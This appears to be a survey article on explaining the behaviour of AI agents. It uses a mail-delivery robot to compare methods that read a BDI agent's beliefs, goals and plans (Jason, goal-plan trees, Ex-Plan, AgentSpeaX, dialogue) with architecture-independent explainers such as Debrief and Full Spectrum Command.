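# Bottom-up and top-down explanation of AI agents: methods tied to one architecture and frameworks meant for many

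## What it takes to explain an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals. Examples include a robot that carries mail around a building, a simulated pilot in a military exercise, and a language-model assistant that searches the web and edits files on its own. Explaining an agent means answering questions about why it acted as it did, in terms the person asking can use. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, calls this work explainable agency and counts it as a subfield of explainable AI, the effort to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people.

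Bottom-up methods build an explanation from the agent's stored facts, goals and plans. Top-down methods start with a general account of what an explanation must contain, then look for that material in a given agent. The choice affects how many kinds of agent a method can serve and how closely its explanations match what happened inside the program.

### How a course of action differs from a single classification

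Most work in explainable AI concerns machine-learning models that make one prediction at a time, such as a classifier that receives a photograph and outputs "dog". *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) contrasts this "data-driven" work with a much smaller "goal-driven" literature on agents. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the data-driven case as a fixed mapping y = f(x) from an input x to an output y. An explanation of y identifies the parts of x that contributed most to it, and the widely used methods SHAP and LIME do this by scoring each input feature.

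An agent has no single x and y. Onyedinma, Gavigan and Esfandiari (2020), in *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI*, include in their definition of an autonomous agent that it acts so as to affect what it will sense later. Each action therefore helps to determine the next input. For this reason Chaduvula and colleagues make the whole trajectory the object of explanation:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

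Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is the observation it receives. Success and failure are properties of the whole sequence rather than of any one entry. Explaining a single step means explaining why the agent chose that action over the others available at that point, and the reason may be something it observed ten steps earlier.

Montese gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes hard and stops, though it could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. A heat map over the camera image would presumably highlight the other vehicle, which anyone at the scene could have guessed. It would not show that the car gave up one aim, changing lanes, for another, staying safe. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, adds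 that people who get only such maps have to work out the course of action themselves, and may get it wrong by assuming that the machine reasons as they would.

Chaduvula and colleagues also applied feature scores directly to LLM agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and calls tools in several steps. Across many runs, the scores showed which kinds of error tend to go with failure. They did not reliably show which constraint the agent had violated in a particular failed run, while a check of that run's record did. The comparison is a little uneven, since nobody designed feature scores to identify a step in a sequence, but it is still relevant because people ask about particular runs.

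### The BDI cycle and a delivery robot

The standard example in this literature is the BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The model is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s theory of human practical reasoning, in which intentions directly cause action. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) gives the usual definitions. Beliefs are the agent's view of the world, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it aims at, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has adopted to pursue, and they must be consistent. In a running program, an intention amounts to a plan the agent has selected to execute.

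The vocabulary comes from everyday talk about minds, but using it here doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. A belief is an entry in a database, and an intention is a plan in memory with some steps still to do. A programmer can pause the program and print them all out, which is a large part of why researchers on explanation like these agents.

Programmers write BDI agents in special languages, of which Jason is a typical one. A plan in Jason has three parts: a trigger (usually the arrival of a goal), a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body that lists the actions. Suppose a delivery robot has the goal of taking a parcel to room 12. It has two plans. One goes through the corridor, takes two minutes and requires that the corridor is not blocked. The other goes across the yard and takes five minutes. In Jason they would look roughly like this:

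```
+!deliver(room12) : not blocked(corridor) <- drive(corridor); hand_over(parcel).
+!deliver(room12) : true                  <- drive(yard); hand_over(parcel).
```

These lines don't include the driving times. The programmer knew them and put the faster plan first, because Jason by default uses the first plan whose condition holds.

When the goal arrives, the robot goes through its cycle. Its camera picks up a barrier across the corridor, and it adds to its beliefs that the corridor is blocked. It selects one of the events awaiting a response, here the new delivery goal. It retrieves every plan triggered by that goal (the "relevant" plans) and keeps those whose condition agrees with its beliefs (the "applicable" plans). This rules out the corridor plan. The yard plan has no condition, so it remains. The robot selects it, commits to it by adding it to its intentions, and carries out the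 first action. Then the cycle starts again. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the steps from event selection to execution in this order for AgentSpeak, the language that Jason implements. According to *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), Jason handles one event and executes one action per cycle, so even a short delivery takes several cycles, and the robot can drop an intention along the way if new observations make it pointless.

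The robot chooses its route based on what it believes about the corridor, even if that belief is false. If the camera had mistaken a shadow for a barrier, the robot would still have gone through the yard.

A trace is the time-ordered record of what an agent observed, decided and did. The robot's trace for this delivery has six lines:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | goal added | parcel in room 12 |
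| 10:00:01 | observation | barrier across the corridor |
| 10:00:01 | belief added | corridor blocked |
| 10:00:02 | plan selected | yard |
| 10:00:03 | action | drive across the yard |
| 10:05:03 | action | hand over the parcel |

Someone who expected the robot to take the corridor will ask why it took the yard instead. This is a contrastive question ("why did you do this and not that?"). The trace alone does not fully answer it, because the corridor plan never appears there. One also has to know that the plan exists and what its condition is. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use almost the same question about two delivery routes. They address the problem by having the trace also record each plan, with its trigger, condition and body, when the agent loads it.

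On a morning when the corridor is free, both plans are applicable and the robot takes the corridor. Beliefs about obstacles don't explain that choice. The reason is instead a valuing, a statement of what the agent prefers or considers important. In this case, the robot prefers the corridor to the yard. It does so because the corridor saves three minutes, but the two lines of Jason don't include that fact, so an explainer can mention it only if the programmer has supplied it.

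Onyedinma and colleagues built a robot much like this one, a prototype for delivering mail in the tunnels under Carleton University in Ottawa, on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner. It follows a line on the floor and reads QR codes to find out where it is. A Jason program makes the high-level decisions, while separate software runs the sensors and wheels. Because of this division, the program's beliefs and plans can explain the choice of a route, but probably not a sudden swerve that began in the wheel controller. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) addresses this problem by routing all of a system's information through one central unit, which contains both the BDI agent and the explainer, the component that produces explanations.

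### Where an explanation starts and how far it carries

Software engineers already speak of bottom-up and top-down ways of understanding a program. *An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* (2025) defines bottom-up reading as inspecting low-level pieces, such as source code, and grouping them into larger ones. Top-down reading starts from the larger structure and follows it down, as far as the code if necessary. One engineer interviewed for the study preferred to work bottom-up but said that the two mix in practice.

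Explanations of agents can run in the same two directions. A bottom-up explanation starts from the agent's parts and data structures and builds up to an answer. To explain why the robot drove across the yard, one would find the plan that action belongs to, the goal that triggered the plan, and the belief that ruled out the alternative. The answer might be "it took the yard to get the parcel to room 12, because it believed the corridor was blocked".

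A top-down explanation starts from a general account of what there is to explain, and then looks for the material in a given agent. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes one such account, which it takes over from earlier work. The person asking has a model M of how the system behaves, some background beliefs B, and a phenomenon T that M and B do not account for. An explanation is whatever information X closes the gap, so that

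M, B + X ⊨ T

where ⊨ means that what stands on the left is enough to justify what stands on the right. Suppose a receptionist knows that the robot uses the yard only when it takes the corridor to be blocked, and has heard nothing of a barrier. The robot's appearance in the yard is T, and the missing X is that the robot believes the corridor is blocked. Nothing in the formula mentions Jason. M could be a Markov chain or an ontology, and X could come from a belief base, a map of obstacles or a log file. Someone still has to find it there, though, and the formula gives no help with that.

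Bottom-up and top-down explanation lead to the same sentence about the robot, which is partly why a BDI agent is a good first example but a poor test. Its parts are already named in the terms that a general account of explanation would use. The same choice between bottom-up and top-down arises with neural networks, but their parts don't have such names.

Explanation methods also differ in how widely they can be used with other agents. An implementation-specific method works only for agents that share one architecture, language or program. *AgentSpeaX*, for example, explains agents written in AgentSpeak and has a working version for Jason. A framework-level method is defined independently of any one architecture and connects to each agent through an interface. VISTA aims to work this way. It is a toolkit that Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) extended in *Explaining Agent Behavior* to explain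 simulated fighter pilots. Such efforts respond to an old complaint. In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues objected that the explanation systems then appearing in military simulators were "not modular and not portable".

Where an explanation method starts and how general it is are separate questions. Bottom-up methods are often narrower than top-down ones, because agents differ most in their parts and a method that begins with the parts tends to inherit those differences. But Winikoff's method is bottom-up, beginning with an agent's goals, conditions and actions, and still applies to a wide range of BDI platforms. It reads these parts from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of goals and the ways to achieve them that fits many such platforms. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, started top-down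 by asking 33 people which explanations of a kitchen robot's surprising actions they found useful, but the algorithms they then wrote in Jason to produce that kind of explanation are for BDI robots.

The need for general explanation methods has grown as agents have changed. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), classical agents, including BDI agents, rely on explicit models of states and actions built in advance. Current agents act where such models are incomplete or exist only implicitly inside a large neural network. A method that explains behaviour by reading an agent's Jason plans cannot be applied to an LLM agent, which has no such plans.

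### Post hoc and faithful explanations

A post hoc explanation is constructed after the behaviour, by a process other than the one that chose it. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour. An explanation can be post hoc whether or not it is faithful. Suppose that an hour after the delivery, an explainer reads the robot's trace and plans and reports that the robot believed the corridor was blocked. This explanation is post hoc and faithful. If a bystander says that the robot took the yard to avoid the lunchtime crowd, that explanation is also post hoc, but it is false, though plausible. A faithful explanation may cite a mistaken belief, as it does in the case of the shadow.

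*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes "introspective" explanations from "post-hoc rationalisation", with a continuum between them. It describes knowing which kind one has as vital when correcting faults or holding someone to account. A rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. For example, if someone moved the robot's lunch hour on the bystander's advice, the robot would still be in the yard the next day.

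Authors use "faithful" in different senses. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) call their explanations of LLM agents trace-faithful, meaning that each claim rests on something in the record of the run. This is a weaker property than naming the real causes. If the robot's trace had left out the observation and the belief, an explanation could agree with all four remaining lines and still miss why the robot took the yard.

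Post hoc methods also get mistaken for general ones. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, group post hoc techniques with domain-agnostic ones as usable across platforms. Davies and Esfandiari's method is a counterexample, since it works after the fact from a log but needs AgentSpeak's triggers and conditions. Chaduvula and colleagues' usage seems better, because they treat the access a method needs to a model's internals as a further distinction among post hoc methods.

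### The trade-off and the positions on it

An explainer with direct access to an agent's beliefs, goals and plans can cite the ones that entered into a decision, but only if the agent has them in a form the explainer can read. An explainer that assumes less about the agent can work with more agents, but has to reconstruct more of what happened. Taylor and colleagues took the second approach by separating the explainer from the agent, and acknowledged that this meant being "a step removed from the internals". Gimenez-Abalos describes the opposite tradeoff, in which explanation techniques "often sacrifice generality to deal with particular agents".

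Researchers have taken different sides of this trade-off, and some have tried to avoid it. Winikoff, like Davies and Esfandiari, explains a BDI agent using its own goals, plans and beliefs. Taylor and colleagues prefer a separate explainer that developers can connect to many agents, and Core and colleagues also want explanation systems that are modular and portable. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, instead build support for explanation into the engine that reasons about the agent's goals. Gimenez-Abalos and Montese estimate an agent's intentions from what it does in different situations, without using its internals. Others start from what people want to know and work back to the agent, as Wang and colleagues did with their survey.

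## Explaining an agent from its own beliefs, goals and plans

### The case for using the agent's own reasons

People explain why they chose a course of action by citing what they believed, what they wanted and which option they valued more. Winikoff takes this finding from the psychologist Bertram Malle and builds on the fact that a BDI agent stores much the same kinds of information. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page from the project behind the agent language GOAL, makes the same observation about beliefs and goals, and raises the question of whether software built this way can therefore explain itself.

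There is a strong case that an agent's behavior can be explained from its own beliefs, goals and plans. Someone who sees a delivery robot in the yard instead of the corridor has to guess why it is there, but an explainer that can read the robot's memory only has to select the belief that ruled out the corridor from everything stored there and translate it into English.

This route also takes little extra modeling, because it needs no model besides the agent itself. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) compare explanations derived directly from an agent's reasoning with explanations that draw on added knowledge. Added knowledge lets a developer fine-tune the explanations, but someone has to model it. They caution that the direct explanations may be of lower quality.

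The quality of an explanation depends largely on which beliefs, goals and plans it includes. Even a modest BDI program works through many plans and subplans, which makes such programs difficult to understand, according to Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021). Even the small delivery robot example is difficult for some methods, because the reason the robot took the yard is in the plan it rejected, not the plan it followed.

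### Selecting a goal or a belief by a fixed rule

Maaike Harbers and her colleagues developed an early method for virtual characters in training games, where a trainee may want to know why a simulated teammate ignored an order. It pairs a hierarchy of the agent's goals with a log of its behaviour. The hierarchy records which goal each action serves. To explain an action, the explainer finds it in the log, looks up its place in the hierarchy, and reports something close to it. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) leaves open which item to report, so that a developer can specify different selection algorithms. Broekens and colleagues tried three, which would give the following for the drive across the yard:

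* **The goal above the action.** The robot wanted to deliver the parcel to room 12.
* **The belief that enabled the action.** There is none to report, because the yard plan has no condition.
* **The next goal or action.** The robot drove across the yard so that it could hand over the parcel.

None of these mentions the barrier. The belief rule would return it if the programmer had written "corridor blocked" as the yard plan's condition, but a Jason programmer doesn't need to do that because the order of the plans already has the same effect.

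After a small experiment with a pancake-making agent, Broekens and colleagues recommended the parent goal as the default explanation, but concluded that every action seemed to need at least one more element. They would add the enabling condition for a step in a sequence, and the parent goal's condition as well for a choice between alternatives. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) also reports survey evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

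### Tracing events backwards

Koen Hindriks in 2012 and Winikoff in 2017 proposed debugging tools that would let programmers select an event in an agent's log and ask why it happened. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea for end users of robots in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. Their agents run in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose interpreter they modified to log events as they occur. The log includes every time an agent creates or selects an intention, finds that a plan's condition holds, selects a plan or takes an action.

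The explainer works backwards through this log using a small set of rules. Two of them matter most for the delivery robot:

```
why(action a)        =  the agent selected a plan that contains a,
                        because why(that selection)

why(selected plan p) =  p's condition held,
                        and the event that triggers p had occurred
```

In each case the explainer looks for the most recent matching event and uses an ID number to check that the events belong to the same intention. This check matters when an agent pursues several intentions at once, because the interpreter may have worked on another intention between selecting a plan and executing it. By default the explanation stops after giving the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention. Users can click on part of the answer to ask for more, such as why the agent held a certain belief.

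For each application, the developer writes a dictionary that translates predicates into English. For example, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". A separate list translates the symbols of the programming language, so `+!` becomes "added the goal". If the developer words a predicate inaccurately, the resulting sentence will be inaccurate too.

If the delivery robot were written in Gwendolen, the answer to "why the yard?" would be roughly that it had the goal of delivering to room 12 and therefore selected a plan that includes driving across the yard. This is correct, but it again leaves out the barrier. The yard plan's condition was trivially true, and the log records only successful checks, so it has no entry for the failed check on the corridor plan. The user could ask why the robot believes the corridor is blocked and learn that it perceived a barrier, but only someone who already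 suspects the answer would ask that. Koeman and colleagues leave why-not questions for later work.

The evidence that these explanations help is informal. Developers of a prototype for surveying oil rigs and wind farms with an unmanned aircraft looked at sample explanations and confirmed that their expert users would find them useful.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings in a goal-plan tree

A method that covers rejected options needs a representation of them. Winikoff, Galina Sidorenko, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum published one in 2021, and Winikoff restates and extends it in his 2026 paper. Harbers's rules extract reasons in fixed patterns, while this method collects every factor that bears on an action. It does so from a goal-plan tree, in which each node is either an action, with preconditions and effects, or a goal with children. A goal's type determines how the agent treats the children:

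* `all` and `seq`: the agent does all of them, in any order or in sequence.
* `one`: the agent picks one of those whose conditions hold.
* `sone`: the agent takes the first one, in a fixed order, whose condition holds.
* `xone`: the agent picks one, and the conditions never hold together.

Suppose the delivery is part of a mail round that starts when the robot picks up a parcel from a tray. Jason takes the first applicable plan, so the choice of route is a `sone` node:

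```
mail_round [seq]
  1. pick_up(parcel)           needs: parcel in tray    effect: parcel loaded
  2. deliver(room12) [sone]
       1. if corridor not blocked:  deliver_by_corridor [seq]
                                      drive(corridor), hand_over(parcel)
       2. always:                   deliver_by_yard [seq]
                                      drive(yard), hand_over(parcel)
```

Driving either route needs a loaded parcel. An explanation is a set of factors, each of them a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V). Without some of the bookkeeping, the rule for explaining an action X is:

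```
D: N            for every goal N above X, except choice nodes
B: c            for every precondition c of X or of an earlier action,
                unless an earlier step was bound to bring c about
B: cond(N)      for X and every node N above it that has a condition
B: not cond(M)  for every alternative M, at a choice above X, whose condition failed
V: M < N        for every alternative M, at a choice above X, whose condition held,
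                where N is the option the agent took
```

The last two lines depend on the node type. At a `sone` node, only alternatives earlier in the order count as failed, and at an `xone` node, no alternatives do. Valuings arise only at `one` nodes, because the other two types never leave the agent with more than one option.

For the question "why did you drive across the yard?", the rule first returns the desires `mail_round` and `deliver_by_yard`. It skips `deliver(room12)`, because a choice node is less informative than the option chosen under it. It then returns the belief that there was a parcel in the tray, which was a precondition of the earlier pick-up. The robot also needed a loaded parcel, but the rule drops this condition because the pick-up satisfied it. Finally, the rule returns the belief that the corridor was blocked, because the corridor option came earlier in the order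 and its condition failed. The explanation's four factors now include the barrier's effect.

Someone may ask why the robot didn't use the yard on a morning when the corridor was free. If the developer modelled the choice as `sone`, the explanation includes the fact that the corridor was free but no valuing, so it doesn't explain why the robot would rather use the corridor. If the developer modelled it as `one`, the explanation adds `V: deliver_by_yard < deliver_by_corridor`, meaning that the robot preferred the corridor. A developer can also annotate the tree with how each option affects the things the agent values, such as by saving three minutes, and the explanation can then give the reason for the preference. The robot behaves the same way in every case, but whether the explanation includes a preference depends on how the tree was labelled.

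### Asking why not the corridor

Winikoff uses the foil, the alternative named in a contrastive question, to filter the full explanation. The filter removes goals that lie above both the action and the foil, since they can't explain the difference. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff argues from Paul Grice's maxims of conversation that a person who asks about this action implies that it was the first surprising one. The filter keeps the choice node where the action and the foil diverge, because the agent made the relevant decision there.

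For the question "why the yard instead of the corridor?", this removes `mail_round` and the parcel in the tray, leaving the desire to deliver by the yard and the belief that the corridor was blocked. The desire nearly repeats the question, so the belief is what explains the choice.

Contrastive explanations, which say why an agent did one thing rather than another, shorten the answer more as the program grows. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetching coffee from a kitchen is asked why it picked up its own staff card. The full answer has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was not in her office. If asked why it didn't take a colleague's card instead, the agent needs to give only two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the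 full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant while the full one kept growing.

People often don't state the foil. The method then finds every valid foil, meaning any action that could have come first under another option at the same choice, and combines the explanations. For the drive across the yard, the only valid foil is the drive through the corridor, so "why the yard?" gets the same two-factor answer. `hand_over(parcel)` is never the first action of an option, so it has no valid foil and the combined explanation is empty. An explainer would have to use the full explanation instead.

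Davies and Esfandiari answer contrastive questions without a goal-plan tree. Ex-Plan works from the trace and the plans recorded in it, in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the action. Here this is the yard plan.
2. It looks for plans whose body contains the foil, and takes the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of the real plan. Only the corridor plan contains `drive(corridor)`.
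3. It subtracts the real plan's preconditions from the foil plan's. Both plans need the delivery goal, so what remains is that the corridor is not blocked.
4. For each remaining condition, it searches the trace backwards from the plan selection for the last event that made the condition false. This is the line at 10:00:01 where the robot added the belief that the corridor was blocked.

The output is a short sequence from that event to the selection of the yard plan and then to the drive. Winikoff's method would return the belief, while Ex-Plan also shows when the robot acquired it, which is more useful to someone checking whether there was a barrier at that time.

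Ex-Plan does less well on the morning when the corridor is free. The yard plan has no preconditions that the corridor plan lacks, so subtracting the corridor plan's preconditions leaves an empty set, and Ex-Plan has no event to report. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that whenever both plans are applicable, the answer depends on how the platform chooses between them, and the trace would have to record that.

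A test of Ex-Plan with an autonomous vehicle shows another weakness. When asked why the vehicle turned left and not right, Ex-Plan identifies the moment when the vehicle dropped the belief that its route choice was "right", which nearly restates the turn. The interesting cause, a report of heavy traffic, appears earlier in the trace. The basic version of Ex-Plan stops at the dropped belief, but it can be extended to find earlier causes if the trace links events to intentions.

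### Explaining one particular run

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent can do in general. A delivery robot may cross the yard a dozen times in a week, for different reasons, and a question is usually about one of those times. Winikoff and four colleagues address this in *AgentSpeaX* by attaching a time to every factor and by taking the factors from plan instances, meaning plans with the actual values filled in, as they stood during the run. They state each part of the method as an inference rule. The one for rejected plans is, in simplified notation:

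```
x is in the body of P, or of a plan that P leads to
P and Q have the same trigger
the agent's beliefs at time ts, when it selected P, did not satisfy Q's condition
---------------------------------------------------------------------------------
B: (not Q's condition, ts)  is part of the explanation of x at time t
```

Let x be the drive at 10:00:03, P the yard plan, selected at 10:00:02, and Q the corridor plan. The rule gives as the explanation the agent's belief at 10:00:02 that the corridor was not free. This explanation would still be right if someone had removed the barrier ten seconds later, because it refers to the moment of selection.

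The time stamps matter more when a plan calls itself. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot scans one location after another, and the question is why it picked up garbage at time 2. The output includes both "garbage" at time 2 and "no garbage" at time 1, because the robot's first check found nothing and led to the next. Without the time stamps, these two beliefs would contradict each other.

AgentSpeak agents communicate by sending messages of fixed types, and the paper adds two, `AskWhy` and `TellWhy`, so that agents can also explain their actions to each other. An `AskWhy` message names an action, a time and optionally a foil. The receiver uses the rules to compute the factors and returns them in a `TellWhy`, or returns an empty set if the action did not occur at that time. The asking agent suspends the intention behind the question until the reply arrives, as it would for any other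 question. A lift controller could use this to find out why a delivery robot did not arrive, with no human involved.

The rules need some changes for Jason. Only plans earlier in the order count as rejected, and a valuing appears only if someone has supplied information about preferences. The rules also assume that each action appears in only one plan. The delivery robot violates this because both its plans end with `hand_over(parcel)`, so the programmer would have to give the two steps different names. The rules don't yet handle plans triggered by a change in belief, and they follow only simple inferences from one belief to another.

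The explainer is a working Prolog program that selects the factors for an explanation, but the researchers converted the trace by hand for the case study. The output is a list of items such as `desire ensure_pick_rec@2`, readable to a Jason programmer but not to a homeowner. The researchers plan to connect the explainer to a language model that would put the factors into ordinary sentences.

### A dialogue to find where two accounts diverge

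All these methods assume that the person's question identifies what they don't know. Someone surprised that the robot went through the yard may have missed the barrier, but they may instead not know that the robot has a plan for the yard, or think it always prefers the corridor. Dennis and Oren address this by including the person's account as well as the agent's. In their method, two participants, intended to be a human and the agent, each hold a trace of what they think happened and a list of plans in order of preference. They reveal parts of these to each other until they find a point where they differ.

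The traces are in SimpleBDI, a reduced language in which a plan consists of a condition, some belief updates and at most one action. The language has no separate construct for goals, so they are written as beliefs, such as `goal_take_sample`. The allowed moves follow the structure of the program. A participant who has to justify an action cites the plan behind it, and one who has to justify a plan cites the beliefs that made it applicable. To justify a belief, they cite either the plan that added it or a percept, which is an observation of the environment.

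Suppose the corridor plan requires the belief that the corridor is clear, and a receptionist asks why the robot did not take the corridor. The robot asks why it should have, and she cites the corridor plan. The robot asks why that plan would apply, and she says that the corridor was clear. The robot replies that it stopped being clear at 10:00:01. She asks why, and the robot cites its observation of the barrier. The dialogue ends there, because a percept comes from outside the program and neither side can justify it further. She now knows that she understood the robot's plans but had a false belief about the corridor.

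The dialogue would end at a different point if she had misunderstood something else. If she had never heard of the yard plan, it would end when the robot cited that plan. If she had been wrong about which plan comes first, it would end with a statement about their order. If the accounts disagree, Dennis and Oren's dialogue lets at least one participant find where. Otherwise, it establishes that the accounts agree.

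This fits how people explain things to each other better than a one-off answer does, but it is demanding for the human. The receptionist needs a view of the robot's plans and beliefs definite enough to compare step by step, and she has to apply the rules of the language without mistakes. In the implementation, a second program takes her role.

### What each method needs from the agent

All of these methods read the agent's internal data, though not the same data:

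| Method | What it reads | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rules (Broekens and colleagues) | Goal hierarchy, log of actions and beliefs | Without the hierarchy, there is no parent goal to cite |
| Backward tracing (Koeman and colleagues) | Log of plan selections, condition checks and intention IDs; dictionary | Without the IDs, the explainer can confuse two deliveries in progress at once |
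| Goal-plan tree (Winikoff) | Tree with node types, record of which conditions held | Without the types, a preference looks the same as a fixed order |
| Ex-Plan (Davies and Esfandiari) | Trigger, condition and body of each plan; every belief change; a foil | If a rule in the program derives "blocked" from other beliefs, there may be no event to cite |
| *AgentSpeaX* | Time-stamped beliefs, plan instances and actions | Without the beliefs at selection time, the explainer can't tell why it ruled a plan out |
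| Dialogue (Dennis and Oren) | Ordered plans, observations and a full trace, for both participants | Without the other side's account, there is nothing to compare |

Jason programs often don't state the preconditions of their actions, in which case AgentSpeaX leaves out the corresponding beliefs. The explanation is then shorter but still true. A missing record of preferences does more damage, because preferences can be the whole explanation, as on the morning when the corridor was free.

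A log of beliefs and plans can't explain what happens before a belief forms. If the robot's camera software mistakes a shadow for a barrier, every method that traces behavior back to beliefs can report that the robot believed the corridor was blocked, and some can trace that belief to the observation. None can explain why the software classified the shadow as a barrier. In many current robots that software is a neural network, so these methods may be unable to explain the part of the system most likely to be wrong.

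Ex-Plan assumes that an agent's plans don't change after it has loaded them. But some newer BDI agents use a language model to write plans at runtime, and AgentSpeaX warns that this can make behaviour harder to trace because such plans lack a stable structure.

### Whether the concepts carry over to other agents

Proponents argue that the concepts behind these methods apply to other kinds of program, even though the code may be tied to one language. Broekens and colleagues built their agent in GOAL but say that other languages could be used. Davies and Esfandiari consider Ex-Plan usable with any framework that produces adequate traces. Dennis and Oren designed SimpleBDI around constructs that they regard as the core of more complex BDI languages.

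This is plausible among BDI languages, and Koeman and colleagues provide a partial test. They ported their logging system from GOAL to Gwendolen, then applied it without further customisation to a third language, a BDI library for Python, where it produced a clear trace of a simple robot program. The rules that turn a trace into an explanation did not transfer because they depend on how Gwendolen handles intentions, so explaining the Python program would have required new rules.

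The claim is more speculative for agents that aren't BDI programs. Winikoff suggests that his method could perhaps work with policy graphs, which summarise what an agent was observed to do in each kind of situation. An explainer would use the graph to ascribe beliefs and intentions to the agent, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have already done for plain why-questions. Explanations would then use the same vocabulary of beliefs, desires and valuings. But the main argument for the bottom-up route was that the explainer reads the agent's reasons instead of guessing them. Ascribed beliefs are inferred from behaviour, so an explanation built on them loses that advantage, even if it is worded exactly like one from a BDI agent.

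## A separate explainer that can serve different agents

A method that reads an agent's beliefs and plans usually needs at least some rewriting for each new kind of agent. Developers of military training simulators met this problem early. After a live exercise, the US Army holds an after-action review, in which soldiers from both sides say what they did and why. In a simulated exercise, many of the soldiers are programs, which can't contribute to the review unless someone gives them a way to answer questions.

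Explanations would also help the people who check these programs. Core and colleagues give the example of a simulated rifleman that fires without consulting its rules of engagement. An observer who can only watch has to wait through repeated runs until the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it, but being able to ask about a single shot might reveal the fault straight away.

### Debrief and Full Spectrum Command

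*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an explainer for a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. The pilot runs on Soar, an architecture in which a program repeatedly selects an operator (a step such as "employ weapons") and applies it to its current state. Rules select the operators, and they fire more than 6,000 times in a typical mission. Johnson argues that explanations made from lists of rule firings tend to fail because they contain too much implementation detail.

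Debrief finds an agent's reasons by experiment instead:

1. During the mission, it records each decision that the developer has marked as worth explaining, along with what has changed in the agent's memory.
2. When a user asks about a decision, it reconstructs the state the agent was in at the time.
3. It runs the agent's decision-making from that state, disconnected from the simulator, to check that the agent makes the same decision again.
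4. It removes items from the state one at a time and repeats the run. If the agent now does something else, the missing item was a reason for the decision.

In Johnson's example, a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief needed seven runs with altered states, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. These facts included that the aircraft was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation.

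The same experiment would work on the delivery robot that took the yard. If one deletes its belief that the corridor is blocked and runs it again, it takes the corridor, so that belief was a reason for taking the yard. This test doesn't require reading either plan. The robot's choice is harder to explain on the morning when the corridor is free, because it then takes the corridor due to the absence of a belief, and there is nothing to delete. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may miss such reasons unless the programmer marks missing information with an explicit value such as "unknown".

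Johnson says that the techniques are not specific to Soar. To apply Debrief to a new agent, a developer would describe what the agent's memory contains and mark the decisions to explain. But *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) points out that Debrief relies on features of Soar such as chunking, which saves the results of problem solving as new rules. This seems right about the program, which uses chunking both to remember past states and to avoid repeating experiments. The underlying idea applies more widely, since it needs only an agent that can be restarted from a saved state with parts of that state removed.

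Van Lent and his co-authors built their own explainer for Full Spectrum Command, a game in which army captains practise commanding about 120 simulated soldiers. Core and colleagues credit this work with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence". The game's AI breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, an order to clear a building becomes one task to secure the perimeter and another to assault the building, which it then divides by floor and room. The explainer logs every shot and every change to a task or unit. After the mission, the trainee can pause a replay, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon:

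* What is its mission?
* What is the status of that mission?
* How is it organised?
* How many soldiers does it have?
* How much ammunition does it have left?

None of these is a why-question. The soldiers secure the perimeter first because a programmer put that task first, and the program contains no reason for the order. So the explainer can't explain to a trainee why the perimeter has to come before the assault, as van Lent and colleagues acknowledge.

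Early versions also explained the behaviour of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. This is an odd reason, since finding such mismatches is one of the main uses of explanations.

### Lessons from expert systems

Core and colleagues objected that both explainers were "tied to a particular AI system". They also thought the designers had overlooked what researchers had learned from expert systems, programs that use knowledge from human specialists to solve problems such as medical diagnosis. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infections, explained itself by translating the rules it had used into English. According to Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, it was very difficult to get a coherent argument this way from many rules. The rules also didn't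 include their authors' reasons for writing them.

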